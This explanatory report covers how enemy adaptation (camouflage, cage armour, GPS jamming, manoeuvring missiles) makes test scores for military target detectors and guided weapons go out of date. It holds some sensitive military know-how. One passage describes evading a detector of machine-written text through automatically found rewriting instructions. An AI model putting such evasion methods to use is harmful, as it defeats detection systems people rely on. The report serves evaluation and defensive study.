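# How enemy adaptation makes military AI test results go out of date

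## What a test score claims, and how an enemy makes it out of date

An automatic target detector is a program that searches sensor data, such as drone video, for objects that matter to soldiers and reports what and where they are. Armed forces test these programs before relying on them. The test evidence for a system is everything people use to show that it works, including scores on labelled pictures, range trials and combat records. All of it describes the enemy as he was when the data was collected. An enemy at war has good reason to change, and the changes that help him most are often the ones that defeat the weapon. Most of the documented cases come from the war in Ukraine, where both armies have kept altering their vehicles and tactics under fire.

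### How developers train and test a detector

Most current detectors are neural networks, programs whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Developers start with pictures that people have labelled by hand with a box around each vehicle and the vehicle's type. During training, a computer runs each picture through the network, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

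A low error on the training pictures proves little, since a large network can memorise them. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory guide for evaluators at the US Department of Defense, describes the usual safeguard. The developer holds back part of the training data, typically 10 to 20%, and uses it to choose between candidate designs. A separate evaluator then scores the finished model on a test set, made up of labelled examples kept out of training, to estimate how well the model will do in use. If the developer ever tunes the model against those examples, they become training data, and Brown and colleagues prefer a completely new test set for the next evaluation.

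The score can take several forms. Recall is the share of real targets that a detector finds. If the test pictures contain 200 vehicles and the detector marks 180 of them, recall is 0.9. A detector could get high recall by marking almost everything, so testers also measure precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. They often combine the two in the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. For detectors that must also name the type of vehicle, the usual measure is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector names the wrong type or badly places the box marking the vehicle.

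### A claim about one date

A commander wants to know how the detector will do on targets that nobody has photographed yet. A test set can help with that only if its pictures come from the same distribution as those targets, where "distribution" means how often each kind of input and target occurs, and what it looks like to the sensor. In a war a distribution has a date. Call it P_t, the distribution at time t. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, measure the quality of a model f at time t by its expected loss over the distribution of that moment. In the notation used here:

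R_t(f) = E over P_t of ℓ(f(x), y)

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, f(x) is the detector's output, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for being wrong. E is the average over all the pictures that the distribution could produce. If x includes only pictures of real targets, and the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, then R_t is one minus the recall at time t.

Now suppose the evaluator tests the model at time t0 and measures an average error M on n pictures. The user cares about R_t, some months later. The difference between the two splits into two parts:

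M − R_t = (M − R_t0) + (R_t0 − R_t)

The first bracket is the sampling error that comes from which n pictures the evaluator happened to get, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The second bracket is the change in the world between the test and today, and it does not depend on n, so testing on more pictures does not reduce it. Han and colleagues prove a bound of the same form. With high probability, an estimate made from older data differs from the present value by at most the largest change over the period the data cover, plus a sampling term that shrinks with more data.

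An evaluator who measures a recall of 0.9 on 400 targets has a standard error of 0.015. With 40,000 targets from the same month, the standard error drops to 0.0015. If recall has since fallen to 0.65, both estimates are too high by about 0.25, but the evaluator with the larger test set has less reason to suspect it because his standard error is smaller.

Brown and colleagues draw the same distinction for military evaluators. More samples reduce the random error in a test result, but poor coverage of the real range of targets biases the result in a direction that nobody knows beforehand. They therefore advise evaluators to adjust the test set when their understanding of the threat changes, and to test the model on threats that were missing from its training data. Testing on such threats is a way to reduce R_t0 − R_t in advance, though it depends on somebody guessing what the enemy will do.

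Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a model was trained or tested on and that of the data it is used on. A setting is nonstationary if its distribution changes over time, so that no single sample stays representative. When UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, announced a report on data and autonomous systems, it included an expert judgement that users cannot always expect a system to perform as it did in testing, because conflict is adversarial and data are hard to collect there.

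### Appearance, class mix and meaning

Suppose a tank crew welds a steel shell over the hull and turret. This changes the tank's appearance by hiding the outline that the network learned, but it is still a tank, and tanks are as common as before.

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured how much camouflage lowers a detector's score. At TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, they trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 mAP on uncamouflaged test pictures of seven of those types, and 56.8 on 303 real pictures of the same seven types under branches, netting or multi-spectral covers. Its score was lowest with branches (54.1) and somewhat higher with netting (60.4). The 30-point drop is not a reliable estimate for a drone looking down from a few hundred metres,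 because the test set was small, came from the web and showed vehicles close up from the ground, where telling similar types apart was harder than finding them. The experiment also did not measure how quickly scores fall as an enemy adapts.

Stein and colleagues then used an image-editing model to paint camouflage onto the training pictures and retrained the detector. It scored 69.9 mAP on camouflaged vehicles. On the old, uncamouflaged test pictures it scored 87.7, against 86.6 before retraining, a difference well within the variation between training runs. So the old test set did not reveal the 13-point gap between the two detectors on camouflaged vehicles.

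The class mix is the shares of tanks, trucks, motorcycles, people on foot and other classes among the targets a detector meets. An enemy can change it without changing how any vehicle looks. Suppose an army stops attacking in armoured vehicles and sends its soldiers forward on motorcycles. The detector still finds both tanks and motorcycles as reliably as it did in the test, but motorcycles are small and it was never good at finding them. Overall recall falls because armoured vehicles, which are easier to find, have become rare.

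In the remaining case, the meaning of an input changes. Suppose infantry start riding to the front in civilian vans. The camera records the same van as last year, but the correct label is now different. More pictures of vans will not help much. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, a study of programs that detect machine-written text, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) state a limit that holds for any two groups a classifier tries to tell apart. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares it gets right in each group, cannot exceed (1 + TV)/2. TV is the total variation distance between the groups, which is 0 when their inputs have identical distributions and 1 when they never overlap. If vans with troops inside and vans with groceries inside look the same to the camera, TV is 0 and the limit is one half, which is no better than guessing. To do better, the user needs other information, such as where the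 van came from, and treating every van as a target instead will hit civilians.

Each kind of change needs a different repair. If the class mix changes, evaluators need only the new class shares to recalculate the score, provided they measured recall separately for each class, as Brown and colleagues recommend when the likelihood of each condition is uncertain. If a vehicle's appearance changes, they need pictures of the altered vehicle, which do not exist until it turns up or somebody builds a copy. If the meaning changes, the existing labels are wrong and people must review them.

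The arithmetic is short. Take a detector with a recall of 0.9 on standard vehicles and 0.4 on modified ones, and let s be the share of vehicles that the enemy has modified. Overall recall is

0.9 × (1 − s) + 0.4 × s = 0.9 − 0.5s

| Share of vehicles modified | Overall recall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

At 10% the loss is small enough that a unit might well blame it on bad weather or tired operators. The same formula applies when the enemy uses motorcycles in place of armour, where s is the share of motorcycles and 0.4 is the detector's recall on them. A test set from before the change has s = 0, so the score on it stays at 0.9.

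### What a random split leaves out

Developers commonly make a test set by pooling all their footage and randomly assigning each picture to training or testing. The method is simple and sound for many civilian purposes, but it doesn't measure how well the system will work after an enemy adapts, which is what a military user needs to know.

If a pool of drone footage runs from January to June and steel shells first appear in May, a random split sends most of the shell pictures to training and the rest to testing. The detector has then already learned shells before it is tested on them, whereas in the field it would have met its first shell without having trained on any. If the shells first appear in July, neither half contains any. The class mix has a similar problem, because both halves have the pool's average mix, which may not match any actual month. And if the same people labelled the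 whole pool under one set of rules, a van that counts as civilian in training also counts as civilian in testing.

Video data also inflates the score, even if the enemy never changes. Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, examined VisDrone, a public collection of 10,209 images taken from only 288 drone video sequences over 14 cities. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of training images in the validation data, and the detector can score well by memorising the background. Patil and colleagues removed 98.5% of this leakage by grouping similar scenes and keeping each group entirely in either the training or the validation data. They also warn that a random split can leave a rare kind of scene out of the validation data altogether, so that a good average score hides the detector's failure on it.

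Having similar frames in both the training and test sets can raise a score a great deal, though the amount varies. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) reports that a detector of floating rubbish in camera images of urban rivers scored 74.7 mAP on a random split, but 30.6 when similar frames were kept on the same side of the split. The share of objects it missed in one class rose from 3% to 37%.

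Removing the twins makes the score a fair measure of performance in the period when the footage was shot, but it doesn't account for the footage's age. To measure the effect of age, the evaluator needs a time-ordered test, in which all training data are older than all test data. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), a malware classifier's accuracy fell from 45.4% on random splits to 20.6% on a split by date, though that gap combines the effects of fewer twins and newer software.

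### Why an enemy differs from weather

Snow, dust and a new landscape all shift the distribution of a detector's inputs, sometimes badly. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026), on microphones that listen for drones, lists changing seasons, new drone models and deliberate imitation of sounds as reasons why such detectors fail. The seasons are the easiest of these to handle, because data from one winter helps with the next and the weather does not change in response to the detector.

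An enemy can adapt to a detector without understanding it. Suppose he has 100 vehicles, half of them modified by crews acting on their own initiative. The detector from the example above searches for them once, and everything it finds is destroyed. It finds 45 of the 50 standard vehicles and 20 of the 50 modified ones. Of the 35 survivors, 30 are modified, so s has risen from 50% to about 86%, and recall on the survivors is about 0.47. This shift happens without orders from commanders. When other crews copy the surviving vehicles, the fleet shifts further towards whatever this detector handles worst.

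*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) formally models this kind of adaptation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects. Contestant sees it and may alter his own features before Jury judges him, but each change carries a penalty. In the paper's example, a school admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number correlates with success at school, and parents respond by filling the attic with unread books. Acceptance is worth 2 units more to Contestant than rejection, so he alters his features whenever he can win acceptance with a penalty below 2. In the military case, acceptance means passing for something other than a target, and the penalty is added steel, lost speed and a crew that can barely see out. Jury does best by anticipating the response and relying on features that are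 hard to fake. In another of the paper's examples, a spammer cannot easily drop the link to his malicious site, because the message is pointless without it. A tank cannot easily do without its gun for a similar reason. Finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable in general, although efficient methods exist for some kinds of penalty. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy weak protection because outsiders can often work out the rule from its results, as an army does when it examines its own wrecks.

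*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) generalises the idea. It writes the data distribution as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, because the data depend on which model is deployed. The developer trains on the data that the old model brought about and deploys the result, the data change again, and the cycle repeats in what the paper calls a "cat and mouse game". The paper proves that this retraining settles on a model that is the best possible for the data it provokes, if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Without those conditions, retraining can fail to settle. The paper also assumes that D stays fixed, so that the same model meets the same data whenever it is deployed. This assumption fits war poorly, because soldiers who have learned to weld shells do not forget how when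 an older model returns. The framework describes well why developers have to keep retraining, but its guarantee that the process settles probably does not carry over to war.

The order of moves does carry over. The detector stays fixed between retrainings, while the evader adapts to it. Ren and colleagues showed how far detection can fall as a result in a civilian setting. Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, caught 96.0% of ordinary machine-written abstracts. After an automated search found instructions for rewriting the text to evade it, the detector caught 27.0%. A writer can query the detector repeatedly at almost no cost. An army loses a vehicle in each failed trial, which ought to slow its adaptation, but it has the same advantage of moving second.

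### Two clocks

How long a test score stays useful depends on two lengths of time. The first is how long the enemy takes to adapt, from when a weapon starts to hurt him until enough of his force has changed to matter. He has to see what is killing his vehicles, find something that helps, and spread it. He can try a change on a single vehicle and learn the same day whether it came back.

The user has more steps to complete than the enemy: notice the drop in performance, collect pictures of the changed targets, label them, retrain the model, test it, and field it to every unit. The drop is hard to notice because a detector records what it found but not what it missed, so its recall cannot be calculated from its output alone. Fewer alarms may mean worse recall or fewer enemy vehicles, and the user needs an independent account of what was on the ground to tell which.

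In the earlier example, the user needs a recall of at least 0.8, which the detector provides until s, the modified share of vehicles, reaches 20%. If that share grows by five percentage points a week, it reaches 20% after four weeks. Suppose the user notices at once and collects new pictures that same week, and that labelling, retraining, testing and fielding take six more weeks. By then half the vehicles are modified, and the recall of the old model, which is still in service, has fallen to 0.65. The new model's score comes from a test set in which only 20% of the vehicles were modified. This mismatch hardly matters if the new model detects modified vehicles nearly as well as standard ones. But if the enemy introduced a second modification in week eight, the new test set contains no examples of it.

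A user can try to update a system faster by skipping the slowest step, labelling new data. Ren and colleagues let their detector of machine-written text adjust to incoming texts without any labels, and it caught 93.3% of the rewritten ones. This worked because machine-written texts resemble one another, so they are easier to detect in a batch than one at a time. Home-made armour may be less uniform, so the method may not work as well on it.

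The shelf life of test evidence is how long it stays close enough to current performance to base a decision on. In the example, it was four weeks, which depended on how fast the enemy changed and on the user's minimum of 0.8, but not on the size of the test set.

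## Guided shells and Patriot interceptors: success rates before and after Russia adapted

The four-week shelf life in that example came from invented numbers. Real figures are scarce because armies rarely publish how well a weapon works while their soldiers still depend on it. Two American-made weapons in Ukrainian service are partial exceptions. Excalibur is a satellite-guided artillery shell, and Patriot is an air defence system that shoots down missiles. Engineers wrote the guidance rules for both instead of training a model on labelled pictures, but success rates exist from before and after Russia adapted to them. Nearly all those rates come from Ukraine, a warring party, and many were made public by officials who wanted something from Washington.

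### How Excalibur finds its target, and how jamming stops it

Before firing, the crew enters the target's coordinates into the 155 mm shell. In flight, an inertial navigation system measures the shell's accelerations and adds them up to estimate its position, and a GPS receiver corrects that estimate with satellite signals. Without those corrections, a constant error b in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the position error is 32 metres after 80 seconds.

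GPS signals travel some 20,000 km and are very faint on arrival, so a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. Kyiv Post describes two ways to do this. Noise jamming drowns out the signals, so the shell has only its inertial estimate to go on and drifts. Spoofing feeds the receiver false time signals, so it calculates a wrong position and the shell steers away from the target. The Washington Post, which obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments of Western weapons in 2024, described the jammed zone as a cone rising from the ground. A shell aimed at something near a jammer has to descend through that cone.

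As late as April 2023, a Kyiv Post analysis credited Excalibur with landing within 4 metres of its target at ranges of up to 50 km. The shell is that accurate only when it receives its GPS signals. Russia jammed those signals, which is a distribution shift because it changed the shell's inputs.

### From 70% to 6%, over a disputed period

*Too Critical to Fail* (Patt, 2024), written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House Armed Services Committee, reports the steepest decline, with Excalibur hitting its targets 70% of the time at first and 6% after six weeks. Daniel Patt is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. His footnote credits Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and names no data set.

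Watling also co-wrote RUSI's *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* (reprinted by The Republic of Agora, 2025). The paper gives the same two percentages but dates the 6% to August 2023, at the height of Ukraine's counteroffensive.

The Ukrainian assessments are closer to a measurement. The Washington Post made them public in May 2024, followed by The New York Times, whose report The Japan Times (2024) carried. According to Kyiv Post's summary of the New York Times report, the assessments covered nearly 3,000 shells that M777 howitzers fired on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts between December 2022 and August 2023.

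| Account | Early hit rate | Late hit rate | Time between | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patt | 70% | 6% | Six weeks | Expert testimony, credited to Watling |
| The Republic of Agora (RUSI paper) | 70% when first deployed | 6% in August 2023 | No starting date | Expert research |
| The Washington Post | Over 50% in early 2023 | Under 10% | Several months | Ukrainian assessment, from observed impacts |
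| Kyiv Post (New York Times figures) | 55% in January 2023 | 6% in August 2023 | Seven months | Ukrainian assessment |

These four rows probably rest on two bodies of evidence, Watling's research and the Ukrainian assessments, so their agreement on roughly 6% is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Patt's figure of six weeks does not fit the other dates. The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War* puts the first deliveries in March 2022 and the first sudden misses in March 2023. If the 70% success rate dates from spring 2022, it took about 17 months to fall to 6%, and in the Ukrainian data it fell 49 percentage points over seven of those months. Patt's figure may describe one stretch of front after jammers arrived. An artillery commander in Ukraine's 45th Brigade told The New York Times that his unit had given up on the shells as early as the start of 2023. But six weeks cannot serve as a general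 rate of decay. The better-dated evidence suggests that Excalibur's record stayed roughly valid for about a year, because Russia had not yet deployed enough jamming, and then became useless within months.

### How much of the fall was jamming

RUSI attributes the 30% of shells that missed at first largely to wrong coordinates from the people calling for fire. The hit rate therefore depended on the observers and gun crews as well as the shells, and the performance of any of the three could have declined between January and August.

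The late figures are also based on limited observation. The Ukrainian analysts warned that crews fired far fewer shells towards the end of the period and that many of those landed unseen. Suppose observers saw half of August's shells and 6% of those hit. The true rate would be 3% if every unseen shell missed and 53% if every unseen shell hit, which would mean hardly any fall. That second case is implausible, but it shows how unreliable the 6% figure is.

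The reported costs don't match the hit rates either. According to Kyiv Post's summary, the cost per successful strike rose from $300,000 in January to $1.9 million in August, with one shell in 19 hitting in the worst case. If one shell in 19 hit, $1.9 million per strike means each shell cost $100,000. At that price, $300,000 buys three shells, which implies a January hit rate of 33%, well below the reported 55%. Perhaps the analysts used different prices, or counted a "successful strike" differently from a hit. Kyiv Post complained that the newspaper accounts never defined a hit.

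It also raised two other possible causes. Excalibur needs slow calculations and programming before each shot, and crews in a hurry may have skipped steps. Ukrainian troops also often locate targets with drones, whose coordinates can be wrong, especially for height above sea level. Jamming can corrupt those coordinates too, in which case Russian electronic warfare would still be to blame, but a better receiver inside the shell would not fix the problem.

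Jamming does not easily explain why guided 155 mm shells from other Western countries also became less effective, since some of them do not use GPS. The Washington Post's Ukrainian sources could not explain this, and US defence officials declined to address it.

Jamming is still the most likely main cause, judging by the record of JDAM, a kit that turns ordinary aircraft bombs into GPS-guided ones. Ukraine began using it in February 2023, and according to the Ukrainian assessment its success rate dropped within weeks, once Russia discovered that it was not resistant to jamming. Improved kits arrived in May. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, although it stayed above 60% for much of the year. Crews cutting corners would be unlikely to produce changes that follow each side's moves so closely.

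Bombs landed between 20 metres and about 1.2 km from their targets. Under the US Air Force's specification, as quoted by Kyiv Post, half of JDAMs should land within 30 metres even without GPS, on flights of up to 100 seconds, if the aircraft hands over an accurate starting position. A 20-metre miss is therefore normal for a bomb that has only lost GPS, but a miss of a kilometre needs a further cause, such as false signals or a poor handover from Ukraine's Soviet-designed jets.

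Not every GPS-guided weapon failed, though. The GBU-39, a small air-dropped bomb that Ukraine began receiving in November 2023, hit its target nearly 90% of the time, according to the Ukrainian assessment. The ground-launched version proved ineffective. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, blamed jamming, as well as tactical and logistical problems, for the failure of a weapon that experts believed was this version.

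Sources disagree about GMLRS, the guided rockets that HIMARS launchers fire. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) cites RUSI data in which the share of successful hits fell from 70% in 2022 to 30% in 2023–2024 and about 8% in 2025. In 2024, one senior Ukrainian official called HIMARS "completely ineffective", while Kyiv's general view was that the rockets still worked but could miss by 15 metres or more. Both views may be right, depending on the target. A miss of that size still damages an ammunition dump, but a rocket that lands 10 metres from a pontoon bridge falls in the water, as another official pointed out.

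### What Washington and Kyiv did about it

Ukrainian officials said that Kyiv sent its findings on the Excalibur guided shell to Washington and got no answer, and that the United States stopped delivering the shells around November 2023. By then most Ukrainian gunners had gone back to unguided shells. A US defence official denied that bureaucracy had slowed the response and said manufacturers sometimes provided fixes within hours or days, but gave no examples.

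JDAM is the only case with a known repair date. The improved kits arrived about three months after the bomb's first use, and by July the hit rate had fallen to its lowest point. The user and the enemy therefore adapted at about the same speed that year, and the repair gained the user perhaps two months.

Ukrainian units also sent drones to destroy known jammers before firing HIMARS, which helped in some cases. The Americans added equipment to the launchers to improve their location data. In January 2024 Ukraine's military command asked for old M26 rockets, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area and have no guidance to jam. Jamming affected Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile less because it has two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which matches the terrain below it to a stored map.

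Patt concluded that it matters who updates a weapon after the enemy adapts. He estimated that Ukrainian drone units with their own programmers reached about 50% efficiency, while units that waited for companies to change the software struggled to reach 20%. He did not define efficiency, and units that can hire programmers may also be better in other ways. Still, his estimate is consistent with what happened to Excalibur, whose users could not alter it.

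### How a Patriot predicts a missile's path

A Patriot battery has only minutes to stop a ballistic missile. It tracks the missile, predicts its path and launches an interceptor, sometimes with seconds left for the final engagement, according to the Associated Press article *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026). The PAC-3, Ukraine's most capable interceptor, must collide with the warhead. Ukraine's air force considers Patriot its only system that can stop the ground-launched Iskander-M, Russia's main ballistic missile. Russia also fires the air-launched Kinzhal.

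Gravity and air resistance determine the path of a missile that is simply falling, so a few seconds of radar tracking are enough to work out where it will be. If the missile instead accelerates sideways at a rate a for t seconds, it ends up ½at² from the predicted point. At 50 m/s², about five times gravity, it moves 400 metres in four seconds. An Iskander-M is less than a metre across, according to *Chiến thuật của Ukraine truy lùng tên lửa đạn đạo của Nga*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Pháp Luật TP.HCM that draws on Kyiv Post. The interceptor can also steer, so it can still hit the missile if it can turn hard enough in the time left. A later manoeuvre moves the missile less but gives the interceptor less time to respond.

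Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, gave the same explanation in August 2025 in Dnevni avaz's *Američki sistemi Patriot u problemu*. He said Patriot's software computes an interception point, which is hard to predict when a missile manoeuvres in flight. Forces News' *Patriot-proof* says Patriot also uses algorithms to fine-tune its effectiveness against a given weapon. If so, a change to the missile outdates that tuning, much as a new vehicle outdates a training set.

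In a report to Congress covering April to June 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency attributed Ukraine's difficulty intercepting Russian ballistic missiles to "recent Russian tactical improvements", including missiles that change trajectory and manoeuvre. The War Zone's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* quotes the passage. A Ukrainian general, Kremenetskyi, confirmed to the defence publisher Janes that interceptions had fallen for this reason. Both judgements come from people with access to secret data, but neither includes a measured success rate for interceptors against old and new versions of the missile.

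### From 37% to 6% in a month

Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles rose over the summer to 37% in August, then fell to 6% in September, "despite fewer launches". These are the best-known figures, published by the Financial Times on 2 October 2025 and quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025). According to Firstpost, they come from Ukrainian air force data that the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group, compiled.

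Chance is unlikely to explain a drop of that size. Russia averaged about 60 ballistic missile launches a month in 2024 and 2025, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation that tracks the air war. If August and September were typical months, Ukraine shot down about 22 missiles in August and four in September.

The dates make it hard to explain the fall in interceptions by missile manoeuvres alone. The Defense Intelligence Agency described manoeuvring missiles as a difficulty in April to June, before interceptions improved. If those manoeuvres were enough to beat Patriot, interceptions should have been low in August too. Either Russia made a further change around September, or something else also went wrong. RUSI's *Iskander* called the causes unclear, since several reports alluded to a software upgrade but nobody had provided precise reasons.

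A simple model shows how many other things could have gone wrong. Write the interception rate as

r = c × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

where c is the share of launched missiles that come within reach of a battery with interceptors to fire, n is the number of interceptors the crew fires at each one, and p is the chance that a single interceptor destroys its target. A better missile lowers p. Salvo size, the choice of targets and late deliveries lower c, and a crew that saves ammunition lowers n. The published figures give only r, and very different values produce the same r:

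| Case (illustrative values) | c | n | p | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| September, if only the missile changed | 0.50 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| September, if only coverage and ammunition changed | 0.12 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| September, if everything changed somewhat | 0.30 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The formula also treats two interceptors as independent, which overstates the benefit of the second, since a manoeuvre that beats one will often beat both. The number fired still matters. American instructors taught Ukrainian crews to fire two interceptors at each target, but Pháp Luật TP.HCM reports that crews commonly fire one to save stock. With p at 0.5, firing one instead of two cuts the formula's success rate per target from 75% to 50%.

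As for c, the Financial Times itself mentioned slower American deliveries of interceptors. Fewer launches in September can also mean a different kind of raid, not just the easier task suggested by the phrase "despite fewer launches". The Straits Times' *Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show*, a Bloomberg analysis from July 2026, found that Russia often aims strikes of fewer than ten ballistic missiles at places that advanced air defences do not cover. These missiles count as failed interceptions even though no Patriot was near enough to try. If Russia spread its fire in September, the interception rate would have dropped without any change in the missile.

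Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung found that Ukraine's interception rates for non-ballistic missiles barely changed that September and that its rate for drones rose slightly to 87%. This makes a general decline in Ukrainian crews or radar coverage less likely, but a shortage of Patriot interceptors is still possible because it would lower only the ballistic rate. The ballistic rate improved again in November 2025, though Russia fired 106 ballistic missiles that month, far above the average.

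Interception rates also vary widely from raid to raid. Ukraine stopped one of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June 2025 and seven of thirteen on 9 July, according to a news summary by Briefly. If the true rate was the same on both days and each missile was an independent trial, chance would produce a difference at least this large, with the lower rate in June, about one time in ten.

The air force's own claims are also uncertain. In RUSI's *Russia's air power roars back into the war with devastating guided bombs* (2024), the air warfare analyst Justin Bronk called over-claiming a consistent problem in long-range engagements. He was talking about aircraft, which can drop below radar and be mistaken for kills. If similar errors inflated the August count of missiles shot down, the fall from August to September was smaller than it looked.

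Russia's changes to the missile probably lowered p in 2025, since American intelligence and Ukrainian officers agree on this and the physics supports it. It is unknown how much of the 31-point drop the changes explain, and the data don't support attributing all of it to adaptation.

### The 2026 figures

Interception rates in 2026 were often worse, and here the evidence points mostly to empty launchers.

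| Date | Launched | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July 2026 | 29, including six high-speed Zircon and Oniks missiles | 0 |
| 1 August 2026 | 27 | 1 |
| September–November 2026 | About 331 (estimate) | 26 |

Before July, Ukraine had stopped roughly a third of the ballistic missiles in large raids, according to the Bloomberg analysis. It found that improvements broadly coincided with President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's announcements of new Patriot deliveries, and that Russia had been putting more Iskander-Ms into each strike over the previous three months. Michigan Public's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026) reported that Zelenskyy blamed the result of the August raid on a lack of interceptors. He was asking allies for more at the time, but the Associated Press separately found that the war with Iran had used up large numbers of interceptors, and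 it estimated that the American Patriot inventory had fallen by at least 65%.

Interceptions resumed later that month. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Resumes Intercepting Russian Iskander-M/KN-23 Missiles* (2026) reports seven interceptions on the night of 27 August, which suggests that Patriot can still hit these missiles.

*Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*, in The New Voice of Ukraine, reports 26 interceptions over 83 days in the autumn. The air force did not disclose how many missiles Russia had launched, so the 8% depends on an estimate by Frontline Data Lab, a group that works from open sources. Zelenskyy put deliveries at 12 Patriot missiles a month, or about 33 over the period. Without older stock, the rate could not have passed 10% even if every interceptor had destroyed a target, or 5% if Ukraine had fired two at each target. The 8% rate is therefore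 close to what the supply allowed, and it gives almost no information about whether Russia's manoeuvres still work.

More production will not close the gap soon. At the autumn's pace, Russia would launch about 1,450 ballistic and hypersonic missiles a year, and firing two interceptors at each would take 2,900. Lockheed Martin delivered just over 600 of the latest PAC-3 type in 2025 and is working towards a capacity of 2,000 a year, for all its customers, by the end of 2030. Ukraine has instead used long-range drones to attack Russia's launchers, factories and suppliers, and has moved some of its own plants and headquarters underground. Both measures reduce the damage without improving the interception rate. Moving factories also gives Russia a reason to choose new targets, which may change the rate again even if the missiles and interceptors stay the same.

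## Cages, shells and nets on armoured vehicles

Ukraine could only infer Russia's missile changes from falling interception rates, but Russia's changes to its tanks have been public from the start because soldiers on both sides film them and post the footage. The changes can therefore be dated accurately, often to the day. The images do not show what share of vehicles carried a modification at any time, because people photograph the unusual ones.

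Crews welded most of the metal cages and shells onto vehicles to stop explosives, especially those on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot steers into a target by watching the drone's camera feed. A warhead that goes off against a screen above the turret loses much of its force before it reaches the armour. Any interference with image recognition was a by-product. By contrast, the defence site TWZ (The War Zone) describes the dazzle paint on some Russian trucks as an attempt to exploit the limits of machine vision.

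### From roof screens to steel cables

The first photographs of roof cages date from July 2021, according to DefenseMirror's *New Top Attack Protection for Russian Tanks Revealed at Army 2023* (2023). On 24 November 2021, TWZ's *Russian T-80 Tank With Improvised Anti-Drone Armor Reportedly Appears In Crimea* described one on a T-80. The article reported no standard design and suggested that units were probably making their own, perhaps after watching drones destroy Armenian armour in the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020. Ripley (2022), writing for Janes, identified cages on the airborne forces' T-72B3 tanks in Russian television footage of 24 December 2021. These tanks had a single flat screen, while others seen earlier that year had a sturdier cage with a tapered front.

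The cages interfered badly with tank radios and reportedly did little against missiles. Russian crews kept them anyway and added to them. By May 2023 a T-72B3 had explosive reactive armour bricks on top of its cage. TWZ's *‘Cope Cages’ Go Mainstream At Russia’s Arms Bazaar* later described tanks with the newest cage and a factory-made wrap that imitates foliage. Meanwhile, FPV drone pilots learned to fly in at a shallow angle, under the cage and sometimes through an open hatch, so later cages also covered the sides.

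On 8 April 2024 a video appeared of a Russian tank inside a steel shed, leading an attack near Krasnohorivka in Donetsk region. TWZ's *Bizarre ‘Turtle Tank’ Appears In Ukraine With Shell Covering It Nearly Completely* noted that the shell severely restricted the crew's view, their field of fire and the tank's mobility. The Armourer’s Bench's *Is The Tide Turning Against The Turtle Tanks?*, a running log of published images, makes it possible to follow the idea almost day by day:

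| Date (2024) | Published images |
|---|---|
| 8 April | First turtle tank, near Krasnohorivka |
| 9 April | Its apparent wreck, after a Ukrainian artillery strike on its base |
| 16–17 April | A second, fully enclosed version with a drone jammer on the roof |
| By 25 April | A shelled infantry fighting vehicle, and a shelled tank reportedly near Chasiv Yar, further north |
| 5 May | A shell with wire cages over its outside, the first "porcupine" |
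| 7 May | A naval infantry brigade's own version |
| 10 May | Turtle tanks in the new offensive towards Kharkiv |
| 14 May | A shelled tank in Luhansk region |

The design spread from one town to three regions in about five weeks, and The Armourer's Bench suspected that nobody was directing this centrally. Published images lag behind events and miss most of the front, so the real spread may have been faster.

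Crews copied the shells because they seemed to work. A Russian channel claimed that 40 drones attacked the porcupine tank and only eight damaged it, and credited this mostly to its jammer. A Ukrainian channel complained that a single tank had used up a lot of drones. Neither claim is a measurement. Mines and artillery still regularly stopped these vehicles. The Lowy Institute's *The truth about Russia’s turtle tanks*, an expert commentary from spring 2024, said that Ukraine probably couldn't finish studying a captured turtle tank before the next version appeared, and that the design would probably be an evolutionary dead end.

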